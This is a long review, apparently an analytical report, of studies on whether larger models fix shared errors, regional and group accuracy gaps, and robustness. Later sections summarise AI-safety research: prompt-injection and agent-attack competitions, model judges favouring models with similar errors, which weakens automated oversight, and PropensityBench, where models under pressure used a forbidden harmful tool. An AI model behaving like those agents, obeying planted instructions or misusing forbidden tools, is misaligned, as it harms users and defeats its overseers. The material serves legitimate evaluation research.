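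It is uncertain how far this carries over to today's systems. The image models ranged from AlexNet (2012) to vision transformers, and the text models were from the era of BERT and GPT-2. The models also differed in many ways besides size, so the results concern accuracy more than scale.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text and can classify images without training for the task. On the selected subsets, these models' correlations stayed positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. This may be a sign that broad training removes the problem, but the researchers caution against that conclusion because the models had no special training on either set of images, or may have seen both online. A better test would repeat the search on the vision-language models themselves, since these subsets were chosen to show where other models fail.

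### Failed by every system

Someone whose voice assistant can't understand them can switch to another only if another one can. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often every system fails the same person. It used a *failure matrix*, with a row for each test example (standing in for a person) and a column for each system on the market. A cell is 1 if the system got the example wrong and 0 if it got it right, so the average of a column is that system's error rate. A row of all 1s is a *systemic failure*, meaning that every system got that example wrong.

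They filled the matrix with results from an audit of commercial systems sold by Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others between 2020 and 2022. The audit covered 11 datasets in three tasks (judging the sentiment of a text, the emotion on a face, and the content of a spoken command), with three systems for each task.

If systems failed independently, the rate of systemic failure, where every system fails the same person, would be the product of their error rates. On one set of spoken digits, the three systems had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent, which multiply to 2.7 percent, but the observed rate of systemic failure was 12.9 percent. The observed rate exceeded the product on all 11 datasets, and it was often about half the error rate of the best system. In those cases, when the best system failed someone, there was only about an even chance that at least one of the others would work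 for them.

Improving Amazon's sentiment system did little for people whose reviews every system misclassified. Between 2020 and 2021, its error rate on 12,000 Chinese-language reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points, a net gain of 303 reviews. Toups and colleagues write that none of this net gain came from reviews that both competing systems had got wrong. The update fixed 78 such reviews but broke 78 others, so some individuals benefited but the number misclassified by all three systems stayed the same. Of all the reviews that the update fixed, 65 percent were ones both competitors already got right, although such reviews made up only 34 percent of Amazon's original errors.

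Across all the datasets, about 10 percent of the cases a system fixed were ones that every other system failed, though these made up 27 percent of the cases it could have fixed. When a system got worse, it added a disproportionate number of new systemic failures, meaning cases that every system failed.

Toups and colleagues tested in several ways whether the leftover cases are harder, and found that difficulty explains part of the pattern. Systemic failures on faces became more common as human labellers disagreed more about the emotion, but they also exceeded the independent rate on faces where the labellers agreed. To reproduce the overall pattern with difficulty alone, the researchers had to assume that about a quarter of examples were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average.

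For skin lesions, the evidence that difficulty explains shared failures was stronger. The failures of two models overlapped more than chance would predict on images that two dermatologists both misdiagnosed, but not on images that both diagnosed correctly. The overlap also varied by skin tone. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent models would have for the darkest skin tones, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. The dermatologists failed together even more than the models did, with no significant difference by skin tone. These numbers are rough because there were only 656 images.

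### Whether better models make the same mistakes

Those commercial systems are long out of date. The pattern could have faded if better models make fewer and different mistakes, but the evidence on language models mostly suggests otherwise.

Measuring this takes some care, because two accurate models agree a lot by chance. Two unrelated models with 90 percent accuracy will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, which makes 82 percent agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a score that subtracts this:

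$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance. In the simple case above, models that agreed on 91 percent of questions would score 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

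One study sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy on two hard multiple-choice benchmarks, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Answers were only slightly more similar on hard questions than on easy ones, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Part of the trend may arise because weak models guess, and guesses rarely match. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, while everyday use of these models is mostly free text.

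*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. More accurate models did this more often, as did models that shared a developer or a base architecture. The paper also suggests a benign explanation, that some wrong answers are closer to right than others and good models may converge on those.

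Newer results are less uniform. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested language models as judges that pick the better of two answers. On the RewardBench benchmark, the errors of frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The average correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. The frontier models were more accurate, so a company that replaced a mixed panel of judges with frontier models would get fewer errors from each judge, but those errors would be more correlated.

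In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of the two best models, a Claude and a Gemini, were almost uncorrelated across 62 tasks (0.12), while the average correlation between weaker models' errors was 0.90. This is only one pair of strong models, but it shows that convergence isn't inevitable.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for both. Part of the reported correlation must come from these shared outcomes, so the high figures are weak evidence either way.

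The nearest recent counterpart to the failure matrix is *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which tested 15 frontier models on two sets of questions. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in the other, about 3 percent of each. A standard statistical model that used only the average correlation between pairs of models predicted 0.1 percent and 0.5 percent. The gap remained when only one model from each developer was included, so similarity between models from the same developer doesn't explain it. The counts are small, and a mistake in an answer key would make every model look wrong. Still, the result suggests that pairwise correlations, which most researchers report, understate how often every model fails on the same question.

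Shared mistakes also affect how people measure progress, because developers increasingly use one model to grade another. Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41. An automated audit like the one Jan Leike relies on could miss faults that the model judging the transcripts shares with the model under test.

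## Scaling experiments on image models, by region and by group

The subset searches start from models' mistakes, and their results don't easily show whom those mistakes affect. Other researchers start from known groups, such as homes in Africa or captions in Bengali, and measure whether accuracy for each group rises as models and datasets grow.

### Europe and Africa

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 image classifiers on photographs of household objects that people around the world had taken and labelled in their own homes. The photographs came from two collections, DollarStreet (38,000 photographs from 54 countries) and GeoDE (61,000 from six world regions). The classifiers ranged from small networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, to CLIP vision-language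 models, the largest of which had trained on 2 billion pictures with text.

Across this range of models, accuracy on three standard tests of distribution shift (sketches, artistic renditions, and objects in unusual poses) improved by an average of 62.75 percentage points, compared with 33.5 points on GeoDE and 18.9 on DollarStreet. DollarStreet accuracy still rose linearly with ImageNet accuracy, which accounted for 93 percent of the variation between models. But a model that was one point better on ImageNet was only about half a point better on DollarStreet, compared with 1.44 points better on the standard shift tests.

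Accuracy on DollarStreet was highest in Europe and lowest in Africa. Better models were more accurate in both regions, but accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe, and the gap between the regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates in the two regions, and a model's ImageNet accuracy didn't predict the size of its gap.

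Much of the tripling happens among the least accurate models. A classifier that recognises almost nothing in either region must have a small gap between them. ResNets, a network design from 2015, already had an average gap of 14.5 points on DollarStreet, and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0. That increase is much smaller than a tripling, though it still contradicts the expectation that the gap would shrink.

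The labels also make old and new models hard to compare. Classifiers trained on ImageNet can only answer with ImageNet's labels, so "medicine cabinet" counted as correct for a photograph of medication, and "salt shaker" for a photograph of salt. This puts photographs from homes that keep medicine in a bag at a disadvantage. CLIP models could use the collections' own labels, and the best one still had a 17-point gap, so ImageNet's labels don't fully explain the gap.

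When Richards and colleagues tested scale directly, the average gap on DollarStreet grew with both model size and training data, but the error bars were too wide to establish a trend. Their conclusion that scaling alone is insufficient is fair, because they found no evidence that scaling closes the gap. Their claim that scaling widens the gap has weaker support.

### From 1 billion to 100 billion examples

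A later experiment at Google DeepMind isolates the effect of data much better. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, 2025) collected 100 billion pictures with accompanying text from the web and drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so models trained on the smallest dataset went through it 100 times. Models of the same size therefore differed only in how many distinct examples they saw.

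The table gives accuracy in percent. The income columns come from DollarStreet, where the poorest homes have up to \$200 a month and the richest more than \$1,998. The region columns come from GeoDE, where Africa always scored lowest and Europe highest.

| Model | Examples | Poorest homes | Richest homes | Gap | Africa | Europe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 billion | 29.4 | 62.0 | 32.5 | 89.4 | 94.1 | 4.7 |
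| Small | 10 billion | 31.6 | 61.5 | 29.9 | 88.4 | 94.0 | 5.5 |
| Small | 100 billion | 32.0 | 61.0 | 29.0 | 88.8 | 93.3 | 4.4 |
| Medium | 1 billion | 33.7 | 63.4 | 29.7 | 92.0 | 95.2 | 3.2 |
| Medium | 10 billion | 35.7 | 65.5 | 29.8 | 91.8 | 95.8 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 100 billion | 33.7 | 64.1 | 30.4 | 93.5 | 96.2 | 2.8 |
| Large | 1 billion | 32.3 | 64.5 | 32.2 | 91.5 | 95.2 | 3.6 |
| Large | 10 billion | 33.9 | 66.9 | 33.0 | 93.4 | 96.5 | 3.0 |
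| Large | 100 billion | 34.1 | 66.1 | 32.1 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 2.7 |

Wang and colleagues write that training on 100 billion examples reduces the disparity between groups. On GeoDE, the gap narrowed at all three model sizes, by less than a point each time. On DollarStreet, it narrowed clearly only for the small model and hardly changed for the other two. The researchers report no repeated runs for these figures, so a change of a point or so could be due to chance.

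The gap can also widen when the worst-off group improves and narrow when it gets worse. With 100 billion examples, going from the small model to the large one raised accuracy by 2.1 points for the poorest homes and 5.1 points for the richest, so the gap widened. When the small model went from 1 billion to 100 billion examples, accuracy fell in all six regions, but its GeoDE gap narrowed from 4.7 to 4.4 points because accuracy fell more outside Africa.

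Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, count a change as fairness without harm only if it narrows the gap and leaves no group worse off than under a well-tuned ordinary model. They use this standard to judge bias-reduction methods, but it applies equally well to using a larger dataset, and the small model fails it on GeoDE.

The reassuring argument depends more on the worst group's own accuracy than on the gap. Its second premise requires every deployment to improve with scale, though not by the same amount. On DollarStreet, accuracy on the poorest homes usually did improve, by a percentage point or two for a hundredfold increase in data. The third premise, that the remaining failures are tolerable, is harder to defend. The large model trained on the most data still misclassified about two-thirds of the photographs from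 the poorest homes, although some of those errors may come from the labels, because this test also mapped DollarStreet's topics to ImageNet's.

The best result for optimists about scale comes from a test in which models matched pictures to captions in 36 languages. Bengali makes up about 0.1 percent of the web data, and the large model's error rate on it fell from 88 percent with 1 billion examples to 61 percent with 10 billion and 57 percent with 100 billion. The error rate on German fell from 29 percent with 1 billion examples to 22 percent with 100 billion, so the gap between the two languages shrank from 59 points to 35. This is roughly what one would expect if models learn rare skills later because those skills need more data.

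A pooled result can hide gains as well as losses. When the training data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion examples, scores on standard tests such as ImageNet didn't change significantly, but the large model's error rate at guessing where a DollarStreet photograph came from fell from 59.1 to 53.7 percent. A developer who watched only the standard tests would have concluded that the extra data was wasted.

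### Misleading backgrounds

Scale can mean more data or a larger model, and the two affect the worst group differently. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. One of their tests, UrbanCars, uses pictures of a city car or a country car pasted onto a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The model has to name the type of car, which may or may not match its surroundings.

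The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of scale and accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that models with more of that kind of scale were always more accurate, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Surroundings | Model size | Data size |
|---|---|---|
| Both match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background misleads | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Object misleads | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both mislead | 0.16 | 0.54 |

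Larger models tended to do better when the surroundings matched the car, but size made little difference when both cues were misleading. Models with more training data did better in every row. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models get better at using context. This helps in most pictures, because a traffic light usually does mean a city, but it causes errors in the few where the context is misleading.

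These correlations reflect many differences between models. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers found 11 sets of models that had the same design, training data and image settings and differed only in size. They compared every pair within each set, 26 pairs in all. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars worst-group accuracy, it was better in 12, worse in 13 and equal in one, and scored 4.2 points lower on average.

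The researchers present that average as evidence that scaling reduces worst-group accuracy, but it comes almost entirely from two related model families, Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2. In all five sets from these families, the large model had lower worst-group accuracy than the base model, by between 10 and 48 points. The nine SigLIP comparisons average a loss of 14.9 points, while the other 17 average a gain of 1.5, so the decline is not a general effect of size. Results outside SigLIP are also erratic. In one CLIP series, the scores went from 72.8 to 48.8 to 70.0 to 78.4 as the models got larger.

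For someone choosing a model, the differences between individual models matter more than the average trend. Three of the models had ImageNet accuracies of 83.0, 83.1 and 85.0 percent, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 31.2, 86.4 and 73.6 percent, respectively. Camelyon17 showed the same pattern, with models that scored similarly on the familiar test scoring very differently on tissue slides from a new hospital.

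### Larger models that do worse

*Inverse scaling* means that larger models do worse than smaller ones on a task. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for it inside standard benchmarks, using 19 open models from four families, with 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. Each model answered 29,386 questions about pictures. The benchmarks sort these questions into subtasks, such as organic chemistry or jigsaw puzzles. The researchers compared every pair of models in the same family on every subtask with at least 20 questions, and counted a case of inverse scaling whenever the smaller model got at least five more questions right.

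They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent. The larger model was ahead in about three-quarters of comparisons.

With so many comparisons, luck alone will produce some cases. Saxena and colleagues give each case a p-value, the probability of a lead at least that lopsided if the two models were equally good. Of the 375 cases, 133 have a p-value below 0.05. Those 133 are the total for all 10,434 comparisons, because a lead of four questions or fewer can't have a p-value that low. If size made no difference, up to 5 percent of the comparisons, about 522, would fall below 0.05 by luck. The true number of lucky cases is probably well below 522, because a larger model that really is better seldom falls behind by luck. But the count of cases is not enough on its own to show that inverse scaling is common, and the researchers call their p-values exploratory.

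The strongest cases are too uneven to be due to chance. On the jigsaw questions in BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model got 84 percent right and its 32-billion-parameter model got 62 percent. Only the smaller model was right on 44 questions, and only the larger one was right on 11. Equally good models would produce a split that uneven about four times in a million, so we wouldn't expect even one in 10,434 comparisons. Another family, Molmo 2, showed the same reversal on the jigsaws. Thirteen subtasks had cases in at least three of the four families.

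One of those 13 is a set of 100 questions about autonomous driving. On these questions, all five smaller Qwen models beat the largest, a 235-billion-parameter model, by 14 to 23 points. The largest Qwen model still had the best overall score on every benchmark in the study, including the one that contains these questions.

Most reversals are local dips in a curve that rises overall. When the researchers compared the smallest and largest model in each family, the smaller one led by five or more questions in 9 of 666 comparisons. Of the 375 reversals, 197 are between neighbouring sizes. A buyer who moves from the smallest model to the largest will therefore rarely do worse on any subtask, but one who moves up a single size, which is probably the more common upgrade, has more reason to test the subtask they care about.

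Saxena and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step. The smaller model's median lead then fell from eight questions to zero, and 96 of the 375 cases still met the original threshold. Not all of this change can be credited to reasoning, because the researchers had picked cases in which the smaller model was ahead. Some of those leads were due to chance, and such leads tend to shrink on any new test. The smaller models also lost accuracy in 251 cases.

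### Two answers about the worst group

Researchers have disagreed about whether model size itself hurts accuracy on the worst group. In 2020 Shiori Sagawa and colleagues at Stanford found that making a network larger could improve its average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on the worst group. A year later Alan Pham and colleagues at Berkeley found that larger models did not hurt the worst group and often helped it. Both teams used Waterbirds, a set of pictures where most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background predicts the type of bird in all but a few pictures.

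The two teams trained their models differently. Sagawa and colleagues knew which pictures were exceptions and gave them extra weight in training. This works for a small network, which can't classify every training picture correctly, because the weights make errors on the exceptions count more. The weights lose most of their effect in a network large enough to classify every training picture correctly. Such a network can use the background for most pictures and memorise the exceptions, which doesn't help it classify new exceptions.

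Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the solution that requires less memorising. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training pictures of birds have the expected background, and the bird is hard to make out in a tenth of the pictures. A network that relies on the background has to memorise 50 pictures, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise 100, so training favours the background. Their remedy was to discard pictures with the expected background until there were as many exceptions as ordinary pictures. With 50 of each, relying on the background means memorising 50 pictures and relying on the bird means memorising only 10, so training favours the bird.

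Pham and colleagues trained their models in the ordinary way, without group labels, and many of the networks were pretrained on other data. A small network trained this way already relies on the background, so a larger one has no correction to undo. A larger pretrained network may also be better at recognising the bird. The two results are therefore compatible. Increasing model size can defeat a correction that only works on small models, but under ordinary training it is often harmless or helpful.

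Most developers are closer to the Berkeley set-up, since they rarely have group labels for web data. This should reassure them only a little, because the models in the UrbanCars comparisons also learned from web data without group labels, and increasing their size hurt worst-group performance about as often as it helped.

### Data aimed at the weak spot

The remedy for a regional gap that needed the fewest resources was retraining on a small amount of the right data. Richards and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and used DollarStreet photographs to retrain only its last layer, which turns the features the network detects into a label. The gap between regions fell from 17.1 points to 5.5 on DollarStreet photographs held back for testing, and from 4.9 to 1.6 on GeoDE, which was not used in the retraining. Both reductions were about two-thirds.

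Average accuracy on DollarStreet rose from 23 to 77 percent at the same time. Much of that gain must come from the model learning DollarStreet's own labels instead of guessing "medicine cabinet". The GeoDE result is harder to dismiss because the photographs came from a different project, although the researchers tested only object types that overlapped with the retraining labels.

A similar approach worked for languages. Seven languages, including Bengali, Telugu and Maori, together made up 0.8 percent of the 100 billion examples. When Wang and colleagues raised each to 1 percent of the training mix, results improved markedly for those languages and declined slightly for the others. Maori's share rose a thousandfold, from 0.001 percent, whereas collecting ten times as much web data would have left it unchanged.

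Selecting data for general quality is less dependable. A common filter uses an existing model to rate how well each picture matches its text, and keeps only the close matches. In the Google experiments, this filter raised scores on Western benchmarks but lowered them on tests of cultural diversity, probably because the rating model was itself weak in some areas. Sarridis and colleagues are more favorable to curated data, reporting that models trained on one curated dataset of about 2 billion examples averaged 78.7 percent worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1 percent for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size.

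But that pair is the most favourable in their results. Another curated dataset, MetaCLIP2, averaged 49.7 percent, worse than the unfiltered one. The filtered and unfiltered versions of a billion-example dataset both averaged 62.0 percent, though the filtered version did far better on the worst group in a test of hair colour. The averages also cover different model designs, so even the 25-point difference may not be due entirely to the data.

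Tan and colleagues also found that training on altered copies of the images often both raised accuracy and narrowed gaps, while most specialised methods for reducing bias did no better than careful ordinary training. In large models that combine vision and language, they found that gaps between groups persisted and that scaling usually helped less than changing the architecture or training procedure.

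### From error rates to causes and harm

Only some of these experiments can show what caused a change. In the Google study, changes can be attributed to dataset size because the smaller datasets are random samples of the largest one. The matched sets in the UrbanCars study come close to isolating model size, but each size is usually a single training run, so a run that went badly could be mistaken for an effect of size. Richards and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues compared models as their developers released them, and two Qwen models of different sizes may also differ in training data, in the component that processes images, or in how the developer adjusted them afterwards. This may not matter to a buyer, who has to choose among released models, but a developer needs to know the cause to predict whether the next, larger model will fix a weak spot.

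None of these studies measures harm, which depends on exposure as well as on error rates. The test collections have roughly equal numbers of photographs from each region, but a real product's users won't be spread so evenly. Estimating harm from the error rate for the poorest homes would require knowing whether people in those homes use the system and what they rely on it for.

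## Surveys of whether more capable language models are more robust

With language models, researchers more often compare finished models from many developers to see whether those that score well on general tests also misbehave less or resist attack better. They usually report a rank correlation, which ranges from 1, when the two rankings of the models match, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other.

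Finished models differ in safety training as well as in size, but one large experiment kept the two apart.

### Size without safety training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2024) measured adversarial robustness in two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). The researchers fine-tuned each model to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email, and then ran automated attacks on it. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes would not count as successful attacks.

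Larger Pythia models were often more robust. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was less robust than one with 124 million, and on comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on two tasks, didn't help on spam detection, and had no obvious effect on the fourth task.

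The exception was a test of whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 would refuse harmful requests under attack, in which each larger model was more robust than the last. These were the only models in the experiment that had already gone through safety training. Howe and colleagues think this explains the trend, because larger models learn more from such training.

They had direct evidence for this from *adversarial training*, in which developers attack a model, add the attacked examples to its training data with the right answers, and repeat. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness. They also often did better when the kind of attack changed after training, which matters for deployments that face attacks not covered in training. But each example takes more computing power to process in a larger model, and larger models needed more computing power overall to become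 equally robust.

Attackers can buy computing power too. Let $D$ be the computing power spent on adversarial training, and $A$ the amount an attacker then needs to succeed 2 percent of the time. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the points for one model lie roughly on a line with slope $s$, which means

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

where $c$ depends on the model. If $s$ were exactly 1, a defender who doubled $D$ would force the attacker to double $A$. For Pythia on spam, $s$ was below 1 at every size. If it were 0.5, say, doubling the defence would raise the attacker's bill by only 41 percent, so when both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

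The lines for larger models lay higher on the chart, and Howe and colleagues suggest that a large enough model might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested. Also, as long as $s$ stays below 1, a higher $c$ only postpones the point at which further training falls behind, so the defender would have to keep moving to larger models.

### Where capability helps

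The best recent evidence for the reassuring argument concerns AI agents that shop. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated online marketplaces and asked agents to buy the one product that best met a customer's request. Each marketplace had one version that showed products neutrally and another that steered buyers towards products the site favoured, using sponsored placements, required costs that appeared only late in the purchase, and similar commercial practices. Nobody was trying to break into the agent, so the benchmark tests something between distribution shift and attack.

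Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6 percent of the time in the neutral version and 17.3 percent in the steered one, but more capable models did much better. On the general-retail site, the success rate for steered purchases at the low reasoning setting rose with model size within OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, from 0 percent for Luna to 11.7 percent for Terra and 51.7 percent for Sol. At its high reasoning setting, Sol succeeded 90.0 percent of the time. The rate also rose across generations, since GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 all scored zero.

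The curve is steep in a domain that matters to customers, but part of the gain comes from reasoning effort, which isn't scale as this debate uses the word. A deployer can choose a low-effort setting to save money and get a less robust shopper. The gain also doesn't extend to every model. GPT-5.5 levelled off at about 50 percent, and all three sizes of GPT-5 stayed at zero.

The gain also disappeared in a larger shop. In a version with 2,112 products over 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning bought the best product 90.0 percent of the time when the site was neutral, but never in 50 attempts when the site steered it. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable. When Li and colleagues gave it a fixed record of the customer's request and a tool for checking its choice before paying, it succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent when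 they only added similar advice to its instructions. The model evidently had the ability, but needed a tool built for this weakness to use that ability.

*Bigger Is Safer* offers a theoretical reason to expect such gains. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Their mathematics covers a simplified transformer (the network design behind most language models) with a single layer. Suppose an adversary can shift the tasks by a distance $r$ from those the model expects. Their bound on the worst error is

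$$R(r) \;\le\; R(0) + C_1\, r\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{r^2}{\sqrt{N}} + \text{small terms}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, $d$ the number of quantities that define a task, $m$ the width of the model's attention mechanism, which stands in for its capacity, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. If people can tolerate an extra error $\varepsilon$, and the last terms are small, the largest safe shift is

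$$r \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{C_1}\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}$$

so a model four times as wide tolerates a shift twice as large.

The $r^2$ term doesn't contain $m$, so for a fixed number of examples the bound cannot guarantee safety beyond $r = \sqrt{\varepsilon\sqrt{N}/C_2}$, however large the model. The formula derived for the ideal model's answer is ridge regression, a standard statistical method in which $m$ doesn't appear either. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ comes instead from what the appendix calls "scaling assumptions", so the argument partly assumes that larger models are steadier.

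Zhang and colleagues' experiment with real models is suggestive at most, and they call the evidence qualitative themselves. They gave 21 models of 0.1 to 7 billion parameters a few labelled examples of safe and unsafe text, flipped some of the labels, and recorded the largest flipped share at which accuracy stayed above 70 percent. With eight examples, that share rose from 0.44 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.59 for one with 3 billion, but with four examples the 3-billion model slightly outdid the 7-billion one. Across all 21 models, accuracy with correct labels had a correlation of 0.90 with the tolerated share. This correlation partly follows from the 70 percent threshold, because a model that scores below it with correct labels can't tolerate any flips. The shares above one half are also odd, since the experiment is described as flipping at most half the labels. When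 half are flipped, the labels carry no information, so a model that still does well must be relying on its training instead of the examples.

### Ten models with faulty instructions

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models as agents on 25 professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and on 25 tasks that use ordinary software tools. The researchers then made parts of each task's information missing, irrelevant or wrong, to test robustness to faulty inputs without an attacker. They compared the share of its original score that each model lost with a composite index of general capability.

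| Model | Capability index | Loss on professional tasks (%) | Loss on tool tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 15.8 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 5.7 | 12.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 2.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 43.1 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 4.4 | 24.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 27.4 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 46.6 | 23.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45 | 14.1 | 31.7 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 15.5 | 48.1 |
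| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 40.5 | 22.1 |

On average, the three most capable models lost 8 percent of their scores on professional tasks and 17 percent on tool tasks, while the other seven lost 27 and 35 percent. Those three are the better choice for anyone who has to pick a model without testing it.

Over all ten models, though, the trend is weak. In the table, the rank correlation between capability and robustness is about 0.30 on professional tasks and 0.36 on tool tasks, and neither is statistically significant. DeepSeek's two models differ by one point in capability but by a factor of ten in their losses on professional tasks. The models' robustness rankings on the two kinds of task are also almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.05, which counts against the argument that each deployment shares in the gains. A bank that chose Kimi K3 because it was the most robust on professional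 tasks would get the sixth most robust of the ten on tool tasks.

Some of that disagreement must be noise. Each model attempted each unaltered task only once, and GLM-5.2 completed just 4 of the 25 tool tasks, so its 55.6 percent loss is measured from a very small baseline. If it had completed 3, the same results on the altered tasks would have given a loss of 41 percent. Xu and colleagues conclude that people should measure a model's robustness in the environment where they will use it. This is sound advice whether noise or real differences explain the disagreement.

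### Persistent attackers and pressure

In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their deployment's rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of them successful, against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. The attack success rate by user session was 12.7 percent. At least one attack succeeded against every model for every kind of forbidden behaviour it was tested on.

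The summary of the results describes the link between robustness and capability as limited, though the analysis found a "non-negligible" tendency for attacks to succeed less often against models with better scores on graduate-level science questions. Individual models often departed from this pattern. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates, and GPT-4.5, which is about ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to attack. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all, in contrast to the shopping results. The difference may be partly because an attacker adapts to the model, while a sponsored listing does not.

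In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do harm on their own initiative. They gave 12 models tasks with a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one. The safe tool always returned an error, and messages put the models under increasing pressure to finish. The models used the harmful tool in 46.9 percent of scenarios on average, from 10.5 percent for o3 to 79.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates had a correlation of about 0.10 with LMArena ratings, which rank chatbots by general ability.

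It isn't clear whether the correlation of 0.10 means that more capable models were slightly more harmful or slightly safer, because the chart's caption relates capability to the rate of harm and the text relates it to safety. The ambiguity hardly matters, since with 12 models a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with anything from about −0.5 to 0.6. Sehwag and colleagues write that capability is largely decoupled from the tendency to do harm, but the data support only the weaker claim that no link was found. The data do clearly show that one of the most capable models of its day could also be the most likely to use a forbidden tool.

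### Tests that disagree about which model is safe

In the surveys so far, "robustness" and "safety" have meant whatever each survey measured. To find out whether it matters which test a developer picks, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran 18 models through the same three agent-safety benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task an agent will carry out.

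Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models, was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm. A likely reason is that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. Llama was also the second easiest to misdirect on InjecAgent, and on R-Judge it recognised only 4 percent of harmless records as harmless. GPT-4.1-nano was the best on InjecAgent but among the worse models on AgentHarm. The rank correlation between the published AgentHarm and InjecAgent scores is about −0.24.

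Other tests have the opposite fault and reward competence. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) named this problem and argued that apparent progress in safety can be entangled with progress in general capability. If a safety benchmark mostly measures knowledge or reading ability, larger models will score better on it, and a developer can present ordinary scaling as safety work. Rising scores on such a benchmark are therefore no evidence for the reassuring argument.

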